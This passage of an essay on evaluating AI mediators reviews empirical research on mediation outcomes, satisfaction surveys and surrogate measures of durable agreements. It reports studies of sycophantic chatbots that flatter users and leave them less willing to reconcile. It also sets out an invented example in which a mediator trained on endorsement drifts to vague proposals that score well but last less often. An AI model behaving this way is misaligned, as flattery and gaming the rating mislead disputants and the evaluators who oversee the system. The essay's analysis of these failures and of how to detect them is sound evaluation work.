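| | Plaintiffs got, at trial | Plaintiffs got, in mediation | Defendants owed, at trial | Defendants owed, in mediation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 74% | 71% | 57% | 62% |
| White women | 60% | 69% | 68% | 49% |
| Minority men | 55% | 40% | 69% | 66% |
| Minority women | 65% | 46% | 75% | 65% |

Minority men who sued got 18 percentage points less than white men at trial and 31 points less in mediation. But white men were more likely to be collecting debts for a business, and such claims tend to succeed. So LaFree and Rack adjusted for nine features of each case, including the size of the claim, whether the defendant had filed a counterclaim, and who had a lawyer.

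After the adjustment, ethnicity and gender made no significant difference at trial. In mediation, minority men still got about 20 points less than white men. Minority women got about 15 points less, but that gap could have been due to chance (p = 0.11). White women had no disadvantage in mediation, and as defendants they may have done better than white men.

The 20 points are worrying but don't prove bias, because none of the nine features measures how strong the plaintiff's evidence was. Defendants admitted owing less when the plaintiff belonged to a minority, which could mean that they were prejudiced or that the claims were weaker. Also, only 48 of the 153 mediations in the analysis had a minority plaintiff.

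The analysis also leaves out agreements to do something other than pay, such as repairing or returning goods. Minority plaintiffs made such agreements about twice as often as white plaintiffs (26% against 13%), and were more satisfied with them than with cash settlements. Some of these plaintiffs may have cared less about the money. But minority plaintiffs were also nearly three times as likely to drop their claims (17% against 6%). In one vandalism case, the defendants had confessed to most of the damage, yet the two mediators described the Hispanic plaintiff as rigid and began helping the defendants work out what they wanted.

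The choice of measure also matters. When the researchers followed Vidmar and left out the part of each debt that the defendant had already admitted, the disadvantage for minority women became significant. But that change depended on only two cases, both brought by professional debt collectors.

Finally, the results depended on who mediated. When at least one mediator was white, white plaintiffs got about 35 points more than minority plaintiffs. When both mediators belonged to minorities, the gap was 11 points and no longer significant. The project's summary describes the disparity as eliminated, which is too strong for a group with 16 minority plaintiffs. The mediators' gender seemed to matter too. In ten cases, two women mediated a claim by a minority woman. All ten settled, nine in the session and one straight afterwards, but in the six that LaFree and Rack could score, the plaintiffs got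 an average of 6% of what they had claimed. Six cases can't support a general claim about women who mediate, but they show that the settlement rate can be high even when plaintiffs get little of what they claimed.

Participants' satisfaction did not match how well they did in mediation. According to the summary of *MetroCourt Project Final Report* (Hermann, LaFree and colleagues, 1993), minority plaintiffs were more likely than white plaintiffs to be satisfied with mediation, and minority women were the most satisfied. White women were the least satisfied, although they did comparatively well. An evaluator who saw only the questionnaires would have concluded that mediation served minority women best.

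*Process Matters* (Howe and Fiala, 2008) examined 281 New Mexico mediations from the same years, almost certainly the same cases, but found that ethnicity and gender made no difference to satisfaction. People were more satisfied if the mediator seemed neutral, kept control of the session and let them give their views. The two findings may be compatible, if minority participants were happier because they rated their mediators more highly on those points. *Metro Court Project* (LaFree and Rack, 2006) archived the interviews and follow-up questionnaires, so other researchers could check this. On either account, the people who got less money were no less satisfied.

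One plaintiff, who owned a jewellery business, had sued a businessman over a silver belt buckle he had damaged. She ended up with an agreement that involved no money. She reported that she was "very satisfied" with the outcome, but she also told the researchers, "I was not happy with it," and said she hadn't been comfortable confronting him.

### Flattery and the willingness to make up

AI mediators have a problem that the Albuquerque volunteers didn't have, at least not on the same scale. Chatbots tend to be *sycophantic*, meaning they agree with users and praise them too readily. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments on how this affects people in a conflict. Cheng and colleagues (2026) added a third experiment when the journal Science published the work, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

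In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each discussed a real quarrel from their past with an AI for eight rounds. One version of the AI endorsed what they had done and the other disapproved. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the endorsing version rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point, than those who talked to the other. They were also half a point less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their behaviour. Yet they rated the AI's answers as better, trusted it more and were keener to use it again.

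The effects were larger in the other two experiments, which used written scenarios where most outside readers had judged the person to be in the wrong. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received disapproving advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering advice. Participants trusted the advice more when told that a human had written it, but flattery swayed them just as much when they thought it came from an AI. An AI mediator may therefore still influence participants who report little trust in it.

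Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral AI for comparison, so the disapproving version may have made people more willing to apologise, rather than the flattering one making them less so. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral AI in a study of 1,099 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They found that one flattering conversation didn't increase blame of the other person or reduce attempts to see their point of view. Flattery may therefore do less damage than Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest.

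For an evaluator, which AI people rate higher matters more than the baseline rating. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, which compared two AIs, the one that left people less willing to reconcile got higher ratings. Training an AI mediator on those ratings would teach it to flatter.

Asking whether people felt understood would not help much either. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI without labels. Fifty-five percent most wanted to keep talking to the flattering one, and they were more likely than the other participants to say they chose their AI because it understood them best. In a separate three-week trial, people who used the flattering AI felt increasingly understood by it, but ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people who used the neutral one.

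Asking about neutrality has the same drawback. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often called the flattering AI "objective", "fair" or "honest".

All these people were talking to an AI alone. In separate private chats, an AI can tell the plumber that he was right to charge $900 and the homeowner that she was right to refuse to pay it. Both would feel heard and rate the AI highly, and each would be a little surer that the other was to blame. An AI can't easily do this in a chat that both sides can read. Evaluators should therefore be most suspicious of high ratings for preparation assistants and for mediators that work through caucuses.

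### Four questions for every participant

A short set of specific questions avoids some of these problems.

| | At the end of the session | Several months later |
|---|---|---|
| Was I heard? | What mattered most to you, and did the mediator get it right? What mattered most to the other person? | Did the result deal with what mattered most to you? |
| Did all the issues come out? | Is there anything about this dispute that you didn't get to raise? | Has anything come up since that you wish you had discussed? |
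| Was I pushed? | Did the mediator push you towards something you didn't want? What did it say? | Looking back, did you feel pushed? |
| Could I have said no? | What did you think would happen if you refused? | Would you make the same decision again? |

The first item covers voice, which procedural justice research and the New Mexico interviews both link to satisfaction. Asking about the other person's concerns is a check on flattery, because the flattering answers in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues were less likely to mention the other person. If the homeowner feels understood but can't say why the plumber is upset, the mediator has done only part of its job. The evaluator can compare her answer with what the plumber wrote.

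The second item detects the quick deal on the $900 that doesn't address the leak. Disputants can report such an omission even when the transcript shows no sign of it, because they know what they left unsaid.

Complaints about pressure easily disappear into a good average. When California Courts surveyed parents who had been through custody mediation in 1991 and 1993, about seven in ten agreed that it had helped them see more ways to work together. But 13% complained that the mediator had pressured them to go along with things they didn't want. In a system with 100,000 users, 13% is 13,000 people. Asking for the mediator's words lets the evaluator find the passage in the chat log. That matters because people may call it pushing when a mediator merely passes on an unwelcome offer, and because flattery can steer them without feeling like pressure. (How pressing affects agreements is a separate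 matter.)

The last item needs an open question because people can be wrong about their options. In Maine, people were often unsure whether they had to mediate. Someone in England's compulsory scheme might think they have to settle when they only have to attend. The homeowner made a choice if she accepted because she expected to lose at trial, but if she accepted because she thought the AI would report her to the judge for refusing, the agreement shouldn't count as a success, however satisfied she is.

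The evaluator should ask these questions of everyone who started, on both sides, including people who refused the deal or left early. Someone other than the AI mediator should ask them, since a user may not want to criticise a system that is still handling the case. The evaluator should also report how often *both* sides answered favourably. In Maine, 67% of individuals who mediated thought the settlement was fair, but both sides thought so in only 44% of cases. For trials, both sides thought the outcome was fair in 24% of cases, so mediation's advantage looks larger when counted by case than by individual.

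Asking participants again later gives relief time to fade, but researchers rarely do it. Of the many studies that Department of Justice Canada pooled, only one measured long-term satisfaction. In the Pennsylvania programme, participants received a second form after six to nine months, and their early and late satisfaction were related. In Albuquerque, a six-month follow-up found that defendants who had mediated were more satisfied with the outcome than those who had gone to trial, while plaintiffs were equally satisfied either way. These findings do not show whether satisfaction predicts a lasting agreement.

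Specific questions can also lead to changes. Resolution Systems Institute, which publishes model surveys for courts, mentions a programme where participants' answers suggested a problem with neutrality, and staff raised it with the mediators.

### Checking the terms themselves

No questionnaire would have exposed the Albuquerque disparities, so an evaluator also has to read the agreements. The obvious benchmark is what a court would have ordered. The evaluator can give a lawyer or retired judge the claim, the defence and the evidence, but not the parties' names or the terms they agreed, and ask for a range of likely awards. Agreements far outside that range deserve a closer look.

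An explicit legal standard makes this easier and may protect the weaker side. A study of divorce settlements, summarised by Resolution Systems Institute, found that women did worse financially in mediation in New York, which then had no child support guidelines, but that mediation made no difference in Georgia, which had them. The two states differ in other ways, so the guidelines may not explain the result, but an AI mediator could easily show both parents the guideline figure before they start to bargain.

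A settlement below the court's figure isn't necessarily unfair. One lawyer in Albuquerque told LaFree and Rack that she let debtors say how much they could afford, because "you get more that way". A plumber who accepts $600 today instead of an uncertain $900 next year may have made a good bargain.

To account for how much each issue matters to each side, the evaluator can use a method from Hale and Gratch, who asked their participants before the dispute to divide 100 points among the issues. To score a deal for one side, the evaluator multiplies the points that side gave each issue by the level achieved on it, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and adds the results. Suppose the homeowner gives 60 points to fixing the leak, 30 to the price and 10 to an apology. If she gets the repair (1), a third off the bill (1/3) and no apology (0), her score is 60 + 10 + 0 = 70.

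The evaluator should collect the points beforehand, because people's priorities shift. In the jersey dispute, participants' rankings before and after had an average correlation of only 0.58. If the homeowner assigns her points after signing, she may give fewer points to whatever she failed to get. But even with points collected beforehand, someone who expects little and asks for little can score 100 on a deal that gives her far less than the law would. The evaluator therefore needs both the score and the legal benchmark.

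The last check is whether some groups consistently get worse terms. As in Albuquerque, the comparison should adjust for the type of case and who had a lawyer, and it should include agreements that involve no money and claims that people dropped. An evaluator can also give an AI mediator the same simulated dispute hundreds of times, changing only the names, to see whether Mr Garcia gets less than Mr Miller. This experiment would be impractical with human volunteers.

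## Testing whether early measures predict lasting agreement

If an evaluator follows every agreement for a year, the developer may have replaced the AI mediator before the results are in. The evaluator could instead use a measure taken on the day of the mediation, such as the settlement rate or a fairness score, as a *surrogate measure*, an early measure that takes the place of a later, more important outcome. This is safe only if the mediators who do well on the early measure also produce the agreements that last, and few researchers have checked whether they do.

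### The Buffalo follow-up

The most direct check comes from two community mediation centres in Buffalo and Elmira, New York. Pruitt and colleagues (1993), in *Long-Term Success in Mediation*, recorded 73 sessions and coded what people said in them. Pruitt (1995), in *Process and Outcome in Community Mediation*, reports that most cases involved a complaint by one person (the complainant) against another (the respondent). Each dispute had one session of about 75 minutes. The researchers interviewed both sides straight afterwards and telephoned them four to eight months later.

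Of the 73 sessions, 63 (86%) ended in agreement. At the follow-up, according to Resolution Systems Institute, 59% of complainants and 62% of respondents said the other side had complied. Most people (76%) said no new problems had come up, and equal numbers called the relationship pleasant and unpleasant. Reported compliance was higher at the Neighborhood Justice Centers of the late 1970s, where between 69% and 90% of people who had mediated said about six months later that the other side had complied.

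Pruitt and colleagues found no relationship between how well an agreement solved the immediate problems and how things stood months later. Clear and workable terms didn't predict long-term success either. If the better agreements had been the ones people kept, an evaluator could still have used early results to rank mediators, despite the drop from 86% to about 60%.

What happened in the session did predict later outcomes. Complainants were more likely to say later that relations had improved if the two sides had worked on the problem together (*joint problem solving*). When respondents thought the mediation had been fair and all the problems had been raised, complainants later reported better compliance, better relations and fewer new problems.

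The finding about respondents is plausible because the respondent is usually the one who has to pay or behave differently after the mediation. An unusual strength of the finding is that the early answers came from one person and the later ones from the other, so the link can't just reflect some people rating everything highly. For an AI mediator, the finding suggests looking closely at the homeowner's questionnaire, even though the plumber brought the case and may be the operator's paying customer.

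### What 73 cases can show

Finding no link between good agreements and lasting ones is weaker evidence against a link than it sounds. Suppose people had kept 72% of the better half of the agreements and 48% of the worse half. Most evaluators would be very happy with an early measure that predicted this well, but a study of 63 agreements would fail to detect the difference about half the time, even if everyone answered the follow-up call.

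The study provides even weaker evidence on whether reaching an agreement affects the rate of new problems, because only ten sessions ended without one. With groups of 63 and ten, the researchers could have reliably detected only a difference of about 40 percentage points or more.

*Disputant and Mediator Behaviors Affecting Short-Term Success in Mediation* (1992), a companion paper, covers 73 hearings at two New York centres, almost certainly the same ones. There, joint problem solving made people more likely to reach agreement, achieve their goals and feel satisfied on the day. Because joint problem solving also went with better relations later, there ought to be some correlation between success on the day and later relations, but it would be small. If joint problem solving had a correlation of 0.4 with each, it would produce a correlation of only 0.16 between them, which a study this size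 would usually fail to detect.

The positive findings also need caution. People solved problems together more often when they had a continuing relationship and when the conflict had not escalated before the hearing, so joint problem solving may partly identify disputes that would have turned out well anyway. The researchers compared many early measures with several later ones, so a few links would appear by chance. Respondents' views predicted all three later outcomes, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but those outcomes were related and do not count as three independent confirmations.

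In workplaces, early and late success do seem to go together. Kalter, Bollen and Euwema (2018), in *The long-term effectiveness of mediating workplace conflicts*, surveyed Dutch supervisors and subordinates a year after mediation and found a generally positive relationship between short-term and long-term outcomes. Long-term effectiveness did not differ significantly between employees who had left the job and those who had stayed. But both outcomes are the participants' own perceptions, and after a year supervisors perceived more compliance with the agreement than subordinates did.

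More studies could show whether early measures predict lasting agreement, but most evaluators stop collecting data too early to test this. The meta-analysis by the Department of Justice Canada includes 20 results on settlement and only five on compliance. Mediation improved both outcomes on average, with an effect of +0.16 on perceived compliance. But these averages don't show whether the programmes with the most settlements also had the best compliance, which an evaluator needs to know when choosing between mediators.

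### Two Maryland results that look contradictory

The two Maryland reports seem to conflict. The Maryland Judiciary's report on mediator techniques found that reaching an agreement had no significant long-term effect, while the Administrative Office of the Courts found fewer returns to court after mediated agreements. The Judiciary's report even repeats the Administrative Office's finding in its recommendations.

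Both results come from regressions that predict whether a case will return for enforcement. The coefficients are easier to read as changes in the *odds* of returning, which are the chance that a case returns divided by the chance that it doesn't. A coefficient of −0.79 multiplies the odds by 0.45.

| | Report on techniques | Comparison with court |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 97, all mediated | 165, with and without mediation |
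| Agreements compared with | Mediations that failed | Cases with no agreement, mediated or not |
| Coefficient (t) | −0.79 (−1.80) | −0.97 (−2.12) |
| Odds of return multiplied by | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Rough 95% range | 0.19 to 1.07 | 0.15 to 0.93 |
| p-value | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The two estimates are close, and their ranges overlap almost completely. One range just includes 1, which would mean no effect, and the other just excludes it. The Maryland researchers reported only results that passed the usual 5% threshold, so they reported only the estimate whose range excludes 1.

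The first estimate may even be the larger of the two. The report on techniques scores agreement as 0 for none, 1 for partial and 2 for full, and almost every case scored 0 or 2. If the regression used those scores, −0.79 is the effect of one step, and a full agreement multiplies the odds of returning by about 0.21. That would lower a 42% chance of returning to 13%. The range around the 0.21 is very wide (0.04 to 1.15), because the model estimates 21 effects from 97 cases, of which perhaps a third returned.

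The regressions also measure slightly different things. In the first, the researchers held the mediator's techniques constant. If asking people for their own solutions leads both to more agreements and to fewer returns, this regression attributes to the technique some of the effect that a simple comparison would attribute to the agreement. In the second, the comparison group includes cases that went to trial.

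Together, the reports suggest that mediated agreements were associated with fewer returns to court, though this may be a selection effect. Neither report tests whether mediators with higher settlement rates have fewer cases return to court.

### What an early measure has to capture

Medical researchers have the same problem. A cancer trial that counts deaths can take many years, so they would rather count something that happens sooner, such as how many tumours shrink. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, argued that a correlation between the early measure and survival isn't enough to justify the substitution. He proposed that if a treatment has no effect on the early measure, researchers should be able to conclude that it has no effect on the later outcome, and vice versa.

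In practice, this requires the early measure to carry the treatment's whole effect. Once researchers know the early result, knowing which treatment a patient had should tell them nothing more about the later outcome. For mediation, the condition is:

P(agreement lasts | early result, mediator) = P(agreement lasts | early result)

If the early result is that both sides signed, agreements reached with mediator A must last as often as those reached with mediator B. The early result must also help predict the later one, or this condition would be trivial.

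One of Prentice's examples shows how demanding this is. Suppose researchers want to judge breast cancer screening by counting advanced cancers instead of deaths. Among women with an advanced cancer, those who were screened must then have the same risk of dying as those who were not, and the same must be true among women without one. If screening saves lives in some way that the count misses, the count will understate its value.

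The Maryland interviews may contain an example from mediation. Taking part in mediation was linked to a better relationship, as people reported it months later (coefficient 0.77, t 2.16). When the researchers replaced taking part with reaching an agreement, the coefficient fell to 0.08 (t 0.22). With 121 people this is only suggestive, but talking to each other seems to have helped the relationship whether or not people agreed, a benefit that a settlement rate would not capture.

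Prentice also stressed that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may be a good early measure for comparing drugs that lower it, but probably not for comparing cholesterol drugs, which protect the heart in a different way. So even if someone showed that satisfaction predicts lasting agreements in cases handled by human mediators in Buffalo, an evaluator couldn't assume the same for a chatbot, which may satisfy people in other ways.

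### Mediator A and mediator B

Suppose a court randomly assigns 100 disputes to each of two AI mediators. Mediator A settles 80 of them, and 55% of those agreements still hold after a year. Mediator B settles 65, and 75% hold.

| | Mediator A | Mediator B |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | 80 | 65 |
| Still holding after a year | 44 | 49 |
| Broken within a year | 36 | 16 |
| Never settled | 20 | 35 |

Mediator A settles many more disputes than B, but B produces more lasting agreements and fewer than half as many broken ones. Settling is strongly correlated with having a lasting agreement (0.57 across the 200 disputes), since a dispute that never settles can't produce one. Judging the mediators by settlements would still favor the wrong one, because A's agreements break more often than B's, so Prentice's condition fails.

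The early result is also statistically stronger. A gap of 80 to 65 would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, while a gap of 49 to 44 could easily arise by chance. An evaluator with these 200 disputes would therefore have significant evidence for A but none for B.

Multiplying the number of settlements by a success rate from past cases doesn't fix this. Companies that run online experiments sometimes estimate a long-run effect by multiplying the short-run effect on the same metric by a conversion factor. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) calls this an "autosurrogate". Across both mediators, 64% of settlements held. Applying that rate to A's 15 extra settlements predicts about ten extra lasting agreements, but A produced about five fewer than the other mediator.

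B's settlement rate is 81% of A's (65/80), so A produces more lasting agreements as long as its agreements last more than 81% as often as B's. In this example they last 73% as often, so B comes out ahead. If B had settled 40 disputes, A would have stayed ahead unless its agreements lasted less than half as often as B's. A large difference in settlement rates is therefore a fairly reliable sign of which mediator produces more lasting agreements, but a small one shouldn't be used to choose between them until someone has checked whether the agreements last.

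Which mediator is better also depends on what happens in disputes that don't end in a lasting agreement. A looks better than the table suggests if parties usually pay half the money before breaking an agreement, while B looks better than the table suggests if people who never settle get a quick and fair trial.

### Combining several early measures

One early measure rarely captures everything, but several together may come closer. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, developed a method for combining them. For mediation, it would work like this:

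1. Take past cases with both early measures and later outcomes, and fit a model that predicts whether an agreement lasts.
2. Collect the same early measures in a new trial.
3. Use the model to predict the later outcome of every new dispute.
4. Compare the average prediction for each mediator.

Suppose past cases show that agreements last 80% of the time when both sides say all the problems came out, and 50% of the time when either side says they didn't. These rates are invented, but the Buffalo study is a reason to ask the question. The evaluator then sorts the 200 disputes by these answers on the day of the session.

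| Early result | Mediator A | Mediator B | Predicted to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed, all problems came out | 13 | 54 | 80% |
| Agreed, something left out | 67 | 11 | 50% |
| No agreement | 20 | 35 | 0% |
| Predicted lasting agreements | 44 | 49 | |

With one extra question, the evaluator ranks B ahead of A without waiting a year. This works because the answers account for the whole difference in how often the two mediators' agreements last. When the parties disclosed everything, A's agreements last as often as B's.

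*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the method's three assumptions. The first is that the new trial compares similar groups, which random assignment ensures. The second is Prentice's condition, applied jointly to all the early measures and the background facts about each case. The third is that the link between early and late results is the same in the new cases as in the old ones. An evaluator who builds the model on human mediators and applies it to an AI relies heavily on that third assumption.

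The method worked well for a job-training programme in California. Athey and colleagues found that employment in the first six quarters could stand in for employment over nine years, with a 35% smaller standard error. But that early measure covered a year and a half, and it tracked employment, just as the later one did. The equivalent for the plumber would be the homeowner's first few payments. A satisfaction form at the end of the session comes much sooner and records opinions instead of payments.

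A hidden common cause can also mislead the model. People who arrive wanting peace may both approve of the proposal and keep to it. Past cases then show a strong link between approval and durability, even if approval does nothing to make agreements last. If a mediator raises approval with better wording but people want peace no more than before, the model predicts lasting agreements that don't happen. In the worst case, the early measure rises while the later outcome falls, which statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how users of an online service could become more engaged in the short term but more likely to leave in the end.

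### Training a mediator on endorsement

Everything so far assumes that the mediator isn't trying to score well on the early measure. Developers often train AI systems to do that, as with the Habermas Machine's model of people's rankings. Such training can stop endorsement from predicting durability, even if it did before.

Suppose an AI mediator handling cases like the plumber's at first makes two kinds of proposal in equal numbers. One deals with both the price and the leak, and the other only with the price. Whenever both sides endorse a proposal, they sign it. An evaluator follows up the agreements and finds that the kind of proposal endorsed more often also leads to longer-lasting agreements, so endorsement looks like a good surrogate for lasting agreement. The developer then trains the mediator to maximise endorsement, and it starts making a third kind of proposal, a warm and vague promise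 that both sides will "work together to put things right".

| Proposal | Endorsed by both sides | Last, if endorsed | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price and leak | 80% | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| Price only | 50% | 40% | 50% | 0% |
| Warm but vague | 95% | 30% | 0% | 90% |

With training, endorsements rise from 65 to 94 out of 100 disputes, while lasting agreements fall from 42 to 32. About 65% of endorsed agreements lasted before training, so an evaluator who still used that rate would expect about 60 lasting agreements instead of 32.

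The evaluator's original follow-up correctly found that, among the proposals the mediator was making at the time, the popular ones lasted longer. Training then moved the mediator to proposals that nobody had followed up, and among those the popular ones lasted less time. This can happen without the mediator intending to deceive anyone, because the training rewards whatever people endorse.

The numbers are invented, and there seems to be no study that follows real agreements before and after such training. But the Habermas Machine's developers do worry about bland statements, and people in experiments gave flattering chatbots higher ratings. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found a related result in business when it tested ways of choosing which customers to target. A policy optimised directly for revenue in the first one to six months did no detectably better over the longer term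 than the company's existing policy. A surrogate index was a much better guide. After the first month, its estimates of the treatment's effect were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue.

Training on a better question would help, but only for a while. If the developer rewards the mediator whenever people say that all the problems came out, it may learn to end every session with a reassuring list of what they covered. People would then say yes more often without having raised any new problems. It is safer to keep some early measures out of training, so that the mediator can't learn to inflate them, and compare them with the measures it was trained on. If endorsement rises after an update but the measures kept out of training don't, the extra endorsement probably means little.

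The evaluator still has to follow up some agreements from every major version, comparing old-version and new-version agreements that had the same early scores. Prentice suggested a similar check for cancer screening, testing whether screening still affected the death rate among women with an advanced cancer and, separately, among women without one. As the Maryland results show, a non-significant difference doesn't prove that the two versions are equal, so the evaluator should report how large a difference the data can't rule out. If agreements from the new version last less often than old ones with the same scores, the old link between early scores and lasting agreement no longer holds, and the evaluator has to estimate it again before relying on any early score.

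## Reading transcripts for mediator behaviours that matter

An AI mediator leaves a complete written record of what it said, which most researchers who study human mediators never had. An evaluator can read it soon afterwards, before anyone has kept or broken an agreement, and can also check whether the system behaves as its developer describes. Human mediators often don't work the way they say they do. *What works in alternative dispute resolution* (Charkoudian, Eisenberg and Walter, 2019) cites a review of civil cases in which some mediators called themselves "facilitative", meaning that they help people talk without judging the dispute. In up to a third of their cases, these mediators still weighed up each side's case, suggested settlements or predicted the verdict.

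Deciding which behaviours to look for is harder. Research on human mediators gives a few usable answers, but many of its results conflict.

### What 47 studies found

Wissler and the American Bar Association's task force began with 91 articles and kept the 47 that measured both what mediators did and the outcomes. They sorted the behaviours into seven categories. The table uses the counts in Wissler (2018), in *2017 Report of the ABA Section of Dispute Resolution Task Force*, with subcategories added together. Each group of three numbers gives the count of unfavourable findings, findings of no effect, and favourable findings, in that order. An adversarial motion is a court filing by one parent against the other.

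| What the mediator does | Settlement and related results | Disputants' views and relationships | Later court action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses | 5 / 14 / 11 | 6 / 6 / 1 | More adversarial motions in custody cases |
| Offers recommendations, suggestions or opinions | 2 / 21 / 19 | 8 / 12 / 7 | No effect |
| Elicits the disputants' own solutions | 0 / 2 / 4 | 0 / 3 / 2 | Fewer enforcement actions in small claims; no effect in custody cases |
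| Addresses emotions, relationships or hostility | 4 / 6 / 6 | 0 / 5 / 8 | Fewer cases back in court in one divorce study; no effect in two other studies |
| Builds trust, sets the agenda, summarises | 8 / 14 / 19 | 2 / 7 / 9 | No results |
| Meets each side before the mediation | 1 / 1 / 3 | 2 / 1 / 2 | No results |
| Caucuses during the mediation | 1 / 7 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 2 | More enforcement actions in small claims; no effect in custody cases |

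No category had a consistent effect. Of the 151 findings on settlement, 65 were favourable and 65 showed no effect. The last column matters most for durability but has the least evidence, all of it from three studies, two of them from Maryland.

The counts are also cruder than they look. The task force gave every study equal weight. A small study that missed a real effect counts as "no effect", and some of the favourable findings come from studies that never tested whether chance could explain their results.

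The results of pressing disputants vary by context. In labour disputes, mediators who pressed hard resolved more of the issues. In community mediation, more pressure went with fewer agreements, but the researchers thought that stubborn disputants had both provoked the pressure and refused to settle. In nearly half of those community cases, the mediator would have decided the dispute if the talks failed, which gives pressure a force that an AI mediator's warnings lack. In two studies of larger civil cases, mediators who pressed had fewer settlements than those who analysed the case even-handedly, but more than those who stayed neutral.

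The findings on disputants' views of pressing are clearer. Only one of the 13 is favourable, and it comes from a simulated quarrel between roommates in which the mediators had about four hours of training.

Some behaviours affect the two sides differently. In employment disputes that settled through the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, people who had complained of discrimination rated mediators who evaluated the case lower than those who only helped the two sides talk. The people they had complained about mostly rated the two kinds equally. The differences were nine percentage points at most, and nobody tested whether they were statistically significant, but they are a reason to keep the plumber's answers separate from the homeowner's.

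Even summarising what people say has had mixed results. When divorce mediators in one study summarised often, couples who settled thought better of nearly everything, while those who didn't settle only thought the process was fairer. In a second study, frequent summaries made no difference to the views of couples who settled but improved several views among those who didn't.

Eliciting is the only category without an unfavourable finding. But only five studies examined its effect on settlement, and two of the four favourable results come from Maryland. A third comes from the community study, where mediators who suggested their own new ideas also had more settlements, and the task force counted those suggestions as eliciting too. The case for eliciting, especially for its effect on what happens later, depends heavily on the Maryland work.

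### Watching mediators in Maryland

The Maryland Judiciary's researchers sat in on 116 small-claims mediations and settlement conferences. One observer coded what the mediator did while another coded the disputants. They recorded only the type of each statement, not what was said. For each session, the researchers then calculated the share of the mediator's coded statements that fell into each of 16 types. If 12 of 60 statements asked the disputants for solutions, the mediator scored 20% on that type.

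The observers trained until the shares they recorded for each type of behaviour agreed at least 80% of the time, and they checked their agreement again after six months. The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds behaviours that tend to occur together, to identify three broader strategies: eliciting, reflecting, and offering opinions and solutions. They measured caucusing separately, as a share of session time.

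The table lists the statistically significant results, after adjustment for the disputants' attitudes and behaviour and other features of the case.

| The more the mediator used | On the day | Three to six months later | Court records after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting | More agreements, more mutual understanding, less sense of pressure | More people said they had changed how they approach conflict | Fewer enforcement actions |
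| Reflecting | More people said the other side took responsibility; more confidence that talking helps | Nothing | Nothing |
| Offering opinions and solutions | Nothing | Less satisfaction with the outcome; fewer people said it was working | Nothing |
| Time in caucus | More sense of pressure and powerlessness, less satisfaction | Less consideration for the other side, less confidence that talking helps | More enforcement actions |

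Offering opinions is the most worrying behaviour for anyone who judges AI mediators on the day of the mediation. Disputants whose mediators gave more opinions were no less happy when they left the courthouse, but they were less happy when the researchers telephoned months later. Reflecting had benefits on the day but none that the researchers could detect afterwards.

Similarly, mediators who had handled more cases in the previous year had fewer cases come back for enforcement, though the difference was only just statistically significant. But their disputants were less likely to say that they had heard and understood each other. An evaluator who relied on the questionnaire from the day of the mediation would have preferred the less experienced mediators.

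### How far to trust the Maryland results

The link between eliciting and agreement partly results from how the behaviours were coded. "Summary of solutions" carries the most weight in the eliciting score, and it includes summing up what the disputants have agreed and handing them the written agreement. A mediator whose disputants settle will therefore be coded as doing more eliciting at the end of the session, whatever caused the settlement. The result still has some value because asking for solutions also counts strongly towards the score, but the estimated effect on agreement is probably too large.

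The court-record results have a different problem. The model of returns to court used 21 predictors, and perhaps a third of the 97 cases returned. That is fewer than two returns per predictor, and a common rule of thumb is ten. With so few returns, dropping one predictor or a handful of cases could change the results noticeably.

The estimates are correspondingly imprecise, and the true effects could be large or quite small. A one-unit increase on the eliciting scale (roughly one standard deviation) multiplies the odds of an enforcement action by 0.35 (95% range about 0.14 to 0.87). Spending an extra 10% of the session in caucus multiplies them by 1.8 (95% range about 1.1 to 2.8).

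Another weakness is that the researchers interviewed only 114 of the 269 participants, so the later results on opinions and caucusing leave out more than half of the people observed. Those they reached had been more likely to say on the day that the mediator listened and understood. But people who had gained confidence during the session were harder to reach, so it isn't clear which way the missing interviews bias the results.

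The researchers related four mediator behaviours (the three strategies and caucusing) to 18 outcomes, which makes 72 tests. Chance alone would produce about four significant results, but there were 15. These were also consistent, in that eliciting and reflecting always looked helpful and caucusing and offering opinions always looked harmful. The outcomes overlap, so this is weaker evidence than 15 independent results would be. Chance is still a poor explanation for the whole pattern, although it could explain any single result.

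It is harder to tell cause from effect. Mediators often send people into separate rooms because the talks are going badly, and talks that go badly tend to produce weak agreements. The researchers adjusted for how hostile the disputants were, which helps, but mediators notice things that a questionnaire doesn't record. Shack (2016), in *Maryland Research Offers Insight into What Works*, adds that the researchers didn't examine what happened inside the caucuses. The harm could come from what mediators did there rather than from separating people.

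### Different results in custody cases

The Maryland Judiciary's *Effectiveness of Mediator Strategies in Custody Mediation*, from the same research programme, reports on 135 observed custody mediations, with two parents in each. Eliciting was again associated with more agreements, and parents were more likely to say that the other parent had listened. But according to Wissler, eliciting was not related to the number of adversarial motions or to any of the views that parents expressed six months later.

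Reflecting was associated with better long-term outcomes in custody mediation than in small claims. Parents whose mediators reflected more were still more able to work together six months later, and more inclined to consider the other parent's perspective. But they were less likely to reach an agreement in mediation. An evaluator who ranked custody mediators by settlement rate would therefore penalise reflecting, even though it seems to help parents cooperate.

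Shack writes that reflecting lowered the chance of settlement in both kinds of case, but the small-claims report found no significant effect, and its estimate was slightly positive.

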